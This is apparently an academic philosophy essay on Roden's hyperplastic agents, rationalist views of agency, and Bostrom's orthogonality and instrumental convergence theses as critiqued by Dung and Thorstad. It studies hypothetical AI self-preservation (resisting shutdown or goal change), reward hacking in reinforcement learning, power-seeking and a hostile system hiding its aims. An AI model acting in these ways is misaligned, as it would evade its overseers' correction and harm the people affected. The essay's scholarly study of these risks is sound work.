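Roden also imagines a hyperplastic agent, one so flexible that the vocabulary of reasons would be no use to it. It can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* gives the example of a hyperplastic agent that associates the taste of milk with unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them, but the hyperplastic agent finds and disconnects the pathways that link milk to the memories.

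His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mental states depend on physical states, but nobody can reliably infer the mental states from the physical ones.
2. A hyperplastic agent has an agenda for changing itself, so it must predict what its changes will do.
3. The changes are physical, so it cannot predict what it will believe or want afterwards.
4. It therefore cannot use beliefs and desires to state its agenda or to predict its own behaviour.
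5. Anyone else who tries to interpret it has the same problem.
6. So talk of beliefs and desires is useless both to the agent and to its interpreters.

The first premise comes from Davidson. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin has been murdered. Davidson holds that both events are physical and that some strict physical law covers them, but that no law connects blood with beliefs about murder. Interpreters attribute a belief by making sense of the whole person, and can revise the attribution when she says something else. Roden doesn't prove this view and admits that reductionists will resist it, but it is a shrewd premise because his opponents hold a very similar view. Followers of Sellars deny that the space of reasons reduces to physics, and Roden notes that irreducible norms would yield the same result.

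However, rules of thumb can be useful even without strict laws. Anaesthetists can predict that a drug will stop a patient from thinking about anything, without a law linking chemistry to thoughts. Roden anticipates this objection and replies that such rules work for creatures like us because our basic design stays the same, whereas a hyperplastic agent can't assume that what held in one phase of its existence will hold in the next.

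That reply works only if the agent keeps making drastic changes. By definition, the agent can alter any part of itself, but it need not do so. An agent with an agenda would have good reason to leave much of itself unchanged, if only to preserve that agenda. Rules of thumb would still hold for those unchanged parts.

Even an agent that changed more often might manage with a coarse model of itself. It might only need to know whether a change would damage its memory or make it stop looking for energy, rather than foresee every belief. It could also make the change in a copy and watch what the copy did. This method has limits, since the copy might behave normally for a month and then do something bizarre. But the agent would still have some use for psychology, contrary to Roden's conclusion.

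Copies also reveal a weakness in step 5. Davidson's interpreters work out a creature's beliefs by asking what would make sense of its behavior, not by examining its brain. If a hyperplastic agent behaved steadily for long enough, people could interpret it without knowing how it worked inside. They could at least see that it protected its ability to change itself, and Dennett would call that a desire.

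The milk example is also in tension with the argument. To remove the memories, the agent has to know which physical pathways carry them, but according to the first premise it could not reliably know this. Roden could reply that the description is for our benefit and that the agent would think of the job in purely physical terms. That seems to be the defensible part of his case, since a being that could edit itself in detail would probably prefer an engineer's description of itself, and would regard "I believe" and "I want" as shorthand that might no longer apply after the next edit.

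Roden doesn't claim that such beings are possible. In the 2018 paper he calls hyperplasticity an "ideal limit" and says that a significant degree of it may be impossible in worlds like ours. He intends the example as "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that our ideas about agents may be parochial. So it refutes bounded posthumanism only if disconnection could produce something like these beings. Neither ordinary functional autonomy nor the example of the fox depends on this extreme case.

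### An agent nobody could recognise

The extreme case raises a worse difficulty, because if nobody could ever recognise a hyperplastic agent as an agent, it is unclear what it means to call it one. Roden presents the problem as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastic agents escape our criteria for attributing agency, so there can be agents we can't recognise. Charybdis replies that this is absurd, because a concept can't cover things to which it doesn't apply, and so anything unrecognisable as an agent isn't one.

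Roden thinks that requiring agency to be recognisable doesn't solve the problem, because someone must do the recognising, and that brings back the unexplained interpreter. This leaves only the claim that agents are whatever we call agents, given our background practices, which is no guide to a future in which "we" may not be around.

Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, writes that a conception of intelligence without intelligibility "is only a dogma". Moynihan explicitly applies this thought to Roden. He grants that there are probably far more possible intelligences than the human one, but he distinguishes the bare capacity to exist from possibility as consistency, which people grasp by telling sound inferences from unsound ones. He argues that all intelligible talk of possible minds relies on this ability to judge inferences, so what Roden calls "posthuman possibility space" has limits.

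Norms of inference constrain people who talk about possible minds, but not necessarily the minds. Geologists also need these norms to talk about rocks, and it doesn't follow that rocks obey them. Moynihan accepts the parallel point about nature. He says nature would exist without rational minds, although the project of explaining it would not. To reach a conclusion about the minds themselves, he would need the further premise that something incapable of making inferences isn't a mind, which is the matter in dispute.

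Scylla's position is also less strange than it sounds, provided there is some account of what agency is. Bacteria maintained themselves for billions of years before anyone had a microscope. Similarly, a self-maintaining system could be so large or slow that no human would ever notice what it was doing. This claim makes sense because "self-maintaining" has a meaning that doesn't depend on our noticing.

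Unfortunately, Roden then gives up the idea that agents maintain themselves. He asks what self-maintenance would amount to for an agent with no fixed boundary or temperature to preserve, and decides that even functional autonomy assumes too much. He calls the theory based on self-maintaining agents UP1, for the first unbounded posthumanism, and replaces it with UP2, which has no fixed concept of agency. The example hardly forces him to do so, because a hyperplastic agent by definition preserves its own hyperplasticity and therefore does maintain something.

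In UP2, the disconnection thesis no longer offers a way to tell when a disconnection has occurred. Roden also drops the distinction between the wide human and the posthuman, because he now suspects that "the wide human" was only another flattering name for "us". People would have to find out what disconnection is by bringing it about. To describe this, he turns to Jacques Derrida and to François Laruelle, a French philosopher who treats philosophy as raw material for other activities rather than as a privileged view of the world. Roden concludes that posthumanism does not think a world but "composes one".

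A political worry remains. Technology may alter the people who are supposed to judge it before they can judge it, so no existing group can settle in advance whether the change should go ahead. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to any technology that transforms its users, whether or not it produces a posthuman. Without a concept of agency, Roden also loses his reason for saying that a toothbrush lost at sea isn't posthuman. Negarestani's charge of dogma has force here, because someone who claims that there could be agents of an entirely unspecified kind hasn't said what there could be. But the charge fails against UP1, which is all Roden needs to reject the rationalist view.

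### Roden's later work

Roden has not clearly answered Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit*. He comes closest in *Ways of Unworlding* (2021), an essay on art that attacks "contemporary rationalist inhumanisms" that use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of "worldmaking" to explain how experimental art revises our concepts. Negarestani's book draws on the same idea, so it is a likely target. Borrowing from Derrida, Roden argues that rules for using a word presuppose that the word can occur again, and that what makes two events repetitions of each other can't itself depend on the rules. He concludes that some of reality must be in place before any conceptual scheme is. This argument is a reply to the rationalists' theory of meaning, and it doesn't address what a mind needs to pursue goals.

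Roden's other work seems to continue in the direction of UP2. The blog synthetic zerØ quoted him in November 2020 describing a "biomorphic" posthumanism as "the insurgency of an Outside". His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2020 handbook chapter on that version of posthumanism, the books *Snuff Memories* (2021) and *Xenoerotics* (2023), and a 2023 talk called "The End of Agency".

This doesn't answer Negarestani's best argument, that organised pursuit of goals requires self-knowledge and that self-knowledge requires language. One could use the older theory to reply. On Wolfendale's account, an animal with control already represents itself as one thing among others and selects what to do next. If that counts as self-knowledge, an agent can have it without language. If it doesn't, Negarestani has to explain why a fox that stalks a rabbit, loses it and tries the other side of the hedge isn't pursuing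 a goal.

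## What the dispute implies for the goals of artificial intelligence

If every agent must answer to reasons, people might be able to argue a powerful machine out of a bad goal, but argument may have no effect on agents that need not answer to reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a machine's intelligence alone determines very little about what it will want. His orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that in principle more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

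Bostrom imagines one machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. He thinks these goals seem absurd for a brilliant mind because we are judging by a small sample of minds. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had nearly the same architecture, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

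He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not imply that designers could easily give a machine the goal they intended.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He separates this from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible ends. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be an excellent planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting what he can bring about.

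### The rationalist objection

A follower of Sellars could object that nobody can separate means from ends so neatly:

1. A general intelligence must be able to correct its own beliefs and methods, so it must answer to reasons.
2. Reasons bear on ends as well as means.
3. So a general intelligence cannot hold any goal immune from criticism.
4. Some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would not survive criticism.
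5. So a general intelligence could not have just any final goal.

This argument is a reconstruction. Negarestani nearly asserts the first three steps, since he thinks a general intelligence must acquire the capacities that human thought requires, and that nothing outside reason can protect a trait from revision. But he made the claim about revision for the features of humanity, not the goals of machines. Brassier's argument about self-correction supports step 1 but concerns theories, not goals. Step 4 is an addition. Negarestani's question about why a machine would want to make coffee that humans like suggests that he expects a machine to lose its arbitrary preferences. That would count against a preference for paperclips, but also against any special concern for human comfort, so even if the objection succeeded, it wouldn't show that such a machine was safe.

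The paperclip maker would still predict and plan even if the rationalist refused to call it intelligent, so Bostrom can concede the word. He points out that a system can fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. To contradict him, the rationalist has to show that a system that kept one goal beyond criticism could not be skilled at prediction and planning.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung sets critics of orthogonality the same task. He argues that being able to assess a goal doesn't entail being moved to change it. He responds to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue, without relying on Sellars, that because humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to do so too. Dung accepts that it probably could, and that it might even write the best papers on ethics. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no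 motive to act on its findings, because giving up that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

Negarestani could object that this treats a goal as a mere drive, whereas he considers it a commitment and so open to correction. But people often fail to do what their commitments require, so he can conclude at most that the machine *ought* to give up paperclips. Something that ignored every reason would not be taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, but this machine might correct its measurements and plans whenever anyone found a mistake in them, and ignore only the question of what the paperclips are for.

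Humans sometimes revise their final goals, and Dung has two answers to this. The first is that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since a hunger striker acts against the drive for food without losing it. But the hunger striker has another goal that outweighs eating, and the paperclip maker by stipulation has only one goal. Dung's second answer is that machines may differ from us because their training may fix their goals independently of their reasoning.

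The mathematician Olle Häggström has tried to show that a superintelligence able to assess what is right would also care about it. Suppose there are objective moral truths, as moral realists hold, and a superintelligence could know them. Suppose also that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism. Then a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right. Realism and internalism are controversial, but both have many supporters. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 percent towards internalism, though he notes that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

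Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that the professor is only using moral words, not really making moral judgements. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that the machine didn't mean what it said. A rationalist who refuses to call the machine a reasoner gives us no more protection from it than the internalist does.

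Peter Railton's objection is harder to dismiss. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features may depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung again answers that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. But if Railton is right about how minds develop, a process that produced broad ability might usually also produce some concern for others. The paperclip maker would then be possible but rare, though only evidence about training could settle whether this is so.

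### The paperclip maker

A hypothetical machine runs its own steelworks, repairs itself, foresees obstacles and deals with nobody. Everything it does is aimed at making paperclips.

Bostrom counts a machine with a goal as possible without asking how it learned to think. Negarestani would ask, because he thinks the organised pursuit of goals requires language and other speakers. On his view, either the machine once learned among speakers or it doesn't really have a goal. The first option is hardly an obstacle to such a machine, which could learn language from people, as the bonobo Kanzi did, and later have nothing more to do with them. The second option depends on the theory of agency that Roden rejects.

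In his 2019 article, Roden lists "a superintelligent but asocial singleton that only wants to produce paperclips" among the things that might be functionally autonomous. A singleton is an agent with no rival strong enough to check it. Such a machine can qualify as functionally autonomous without sharing norms with anyone. If Roden is right, the rationalists can't rule it out just by analysing what an agent is.

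Roden removes one conceptual objection to the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't show that anyone could build the machine, or that anyone is likely to. A machine devoted to saving whales would meet the same definition.

The same article suggests a reason to doubt that the paperclip maker would last. Roden thinks technology changes the world so unpredictably that an agent must keep "its ability to acquire new ends and purposes", or it will be too closely fitted to conditions that are about to disappear. The paperclip maker will never acquire a new final end, but Bostrom would reply that it needs only new subgoals. It could switch from steel to aluminium, or spend a century mining asteroids, and still have the same final end of making paperclips.

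Bostrom describes circumstances in which an agent would change its final goals. If other agents refused to deal with it unless it really valued keeping promises, it could gain by coming to value this for its own sake. Other agents can therefore affect what a machine wants, though not in the way the rationalists have in mind. The machine would adopt the new goal because it benefits from doing so, without anyone having shown it that paperclips are worthless. This incentive would not apply to an asocial machine, which has no one to bargain with.

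Dung draws his evidence about real systems from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its trainers specify. Trainers can reward almost anything, and the system often becomes very good at earning that reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung concludes that in such systems the goal and the skill are independent. He leaves open whether trainers could produce a wide range of real-world abilities with just any reward, and Railton's objection depends on the answer.

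He also tends to identify a system's goal with its reward, which is too simple. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. This is compatible with the independence of skill and goal and, if anything, shows that a competent system can end up with a goal nobody chose.

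### Would powerful machines share the same drives?

The paperclip maker is frightening mostly because of what it might do in pursuit of its goal. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The paperclip maker has reason to stay in existence so that it can keep making paperclips, and to prevent changes to its goal, since a future self that wanted something else would stop making them. People might therefore be able to predict some of a machine's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

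The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already proposed in 2008 that advanced systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom shares the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

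Nick Land rejects orthogonality because of these drives. He thinks the supposedly instrumental aims are the only ones intelligence really has, and that a machine devoted to improving its own intelligence would therefore defeat any machine limited to making paperclips. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the machines answer to reasons.

Omohundro speculated about the goals of generally intelligent robots. Roden asks whether a robot that could alter itself without limit would have goals in the familiar sense. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, he credits Omohundro's 2008 paper with the original inspiration for the hyperplastic agent, a being that can rewrite any part of itself. Roden also published an essay on the drives, "Posthuman Hyperplasticity: Smearing Omohundro's Basic AI Drives", in *Humanity Plus Magazine* in 2013.

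If Roden's argument works, an agent that could change any part of itself couldn't use beliefs and desires to specify what those changes should achieve. An instruction such as "keep wanting paperclips" would be useless to it, and it would need instructions it could check against its physical make-up.

Bostrom allows that a powerful system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. He also imagines software agents that swap memories and redesign their personalities until a population of them resembles a "functional soup". But he thinks final values would then be the best way to tell these agents apart, because their goals would persist when their bodies and characters didn't. Roden doubts that even the goals would persist in a form that the agent or an observer could rely on. If hyperplastic agents are possible, the term "final goal" may not apply to every powerful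 system, and some of them would have no position on the goal axis of Bostrom's graph.

Roden's account is closer to Omohundro's and Bostrom's than it may seem, however. Roden says that the agent will avoid changes that would kill it or end its hyperplasticity. These tendencies are much like Omohundro's drives, described without psychological terms. A final goal in Bostrom's sense can be a state of the world, so an agent might check whether a modified copy of itself still produced paperclips without caring whether the copy "wanted" them. Dung uses "goal" in a similarly modest sense, for certain patterns in a system's behaviour. Roden's argument counts against goals in this sense only if no such pattern lasts.

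Thorstad challenges instrumental convergence on more ordinary grounds. He separates three claims that its defenders often treat as one: that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals; that a wide range of agents would pursue those things; and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the leading defences of convergence don't establish the third claim, which arguments for catastrophe require.

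One defence is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose a machine can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, each of two places in the left room at 2, and each of two places in the right room at 1, so it will shut down. If the values of shutdown and one place on the right are swapped, the machine will go right instead. Most rearrangements of the values favour a room, because the rooms contain four places and shutdown is a single outcome. Turner and colleagues take such results to suggest that machines will tend to resist being turned off.

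Thorstad replies that a machine acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the machine does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem supports the prediction that the machine will go there. Either there is an easy way to make machines harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what they will do. This is a good objection, and it also applies to careless uses of orthogonality, because we can learn little about which minds people will build from the number of possible minds that want strange things.

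Thorstad is less persuasive when he uses a chatbot as evidence. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows a machine needn't interpret its instructions in a stupidly literal way. But Dung's paperclip maker could give the same answer, since Dung grants that it knows what is right. The bank example doesn't apply to the paperclip maker either, because it has no second value to hold it back. Thorstad gives reasons to think such machines would be unusual, but not that one would be harmless.

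### Judging posthumans after the fact

Roden draws an ethical conclusion from how little anyone knows about future agents. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) argues that radically nonhuman lives could not be evaluated by principles such as personal autonomy, yet that it would be morally unacceptable for transhumanists to ignore them. He illustrates the difficulty in *The Disconnection Thesis* with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to follow and grind up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Although Stross can stipulate that this future is dreadful, Roden thinks that people facing real posthumans could not simply assume it.

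Roden's solution is to create posthumans in order to evaluate them. He expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer the outcome of the process from its starting point. People could therefore evaluate posthumans only after some had appeared. He concludes that, because we have a duty to evaluate what our technology produces, we have an interest in helping to produce posthumans or in becoming them. He puts the point more bluntly in his 2018 paper, writing that posthuman prospects "can be identified or evaluated only by bringing them about".

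The obvious objection is that this may be too late. Roden admits that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, and he considers the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to take the risk. He replies that a version strict enough to forbid all uncertainty would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A more moderate version would require reasonable evidence of harm before anyone acted to prevent it. He thinks this evidence won't exist until the technology is about to produce a disconnection, just as nobody reading Frege or Boole in the nineteenth century could have predicted how computer programming would change the world.

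But people can have reasonable evidence of danger without a forecast of that kind. They can see that a paperclip maker would have a motive to resist correction without knowing what its inner life would be like. Bostrom's theses may be wrong, and Thorstad shows that the arguments for the worst outcomes have gaps, but these are reasons for further study before anyone builds the machine. Roden's own reply also leaves people a chance to stop, since a technology on the verge of producing a disconnection has not yet produced one. They could examine a prototype at that stage and refuse to develop it further, though Thorstad notes that a system with hostile aims would have good reason to hide them.

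Roden takes his idea of emergence from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that people can predict further cases of an emergent event once they have observed the first. Such predictions would help with a second disconnection only if the first left people able to act on what they had learned.
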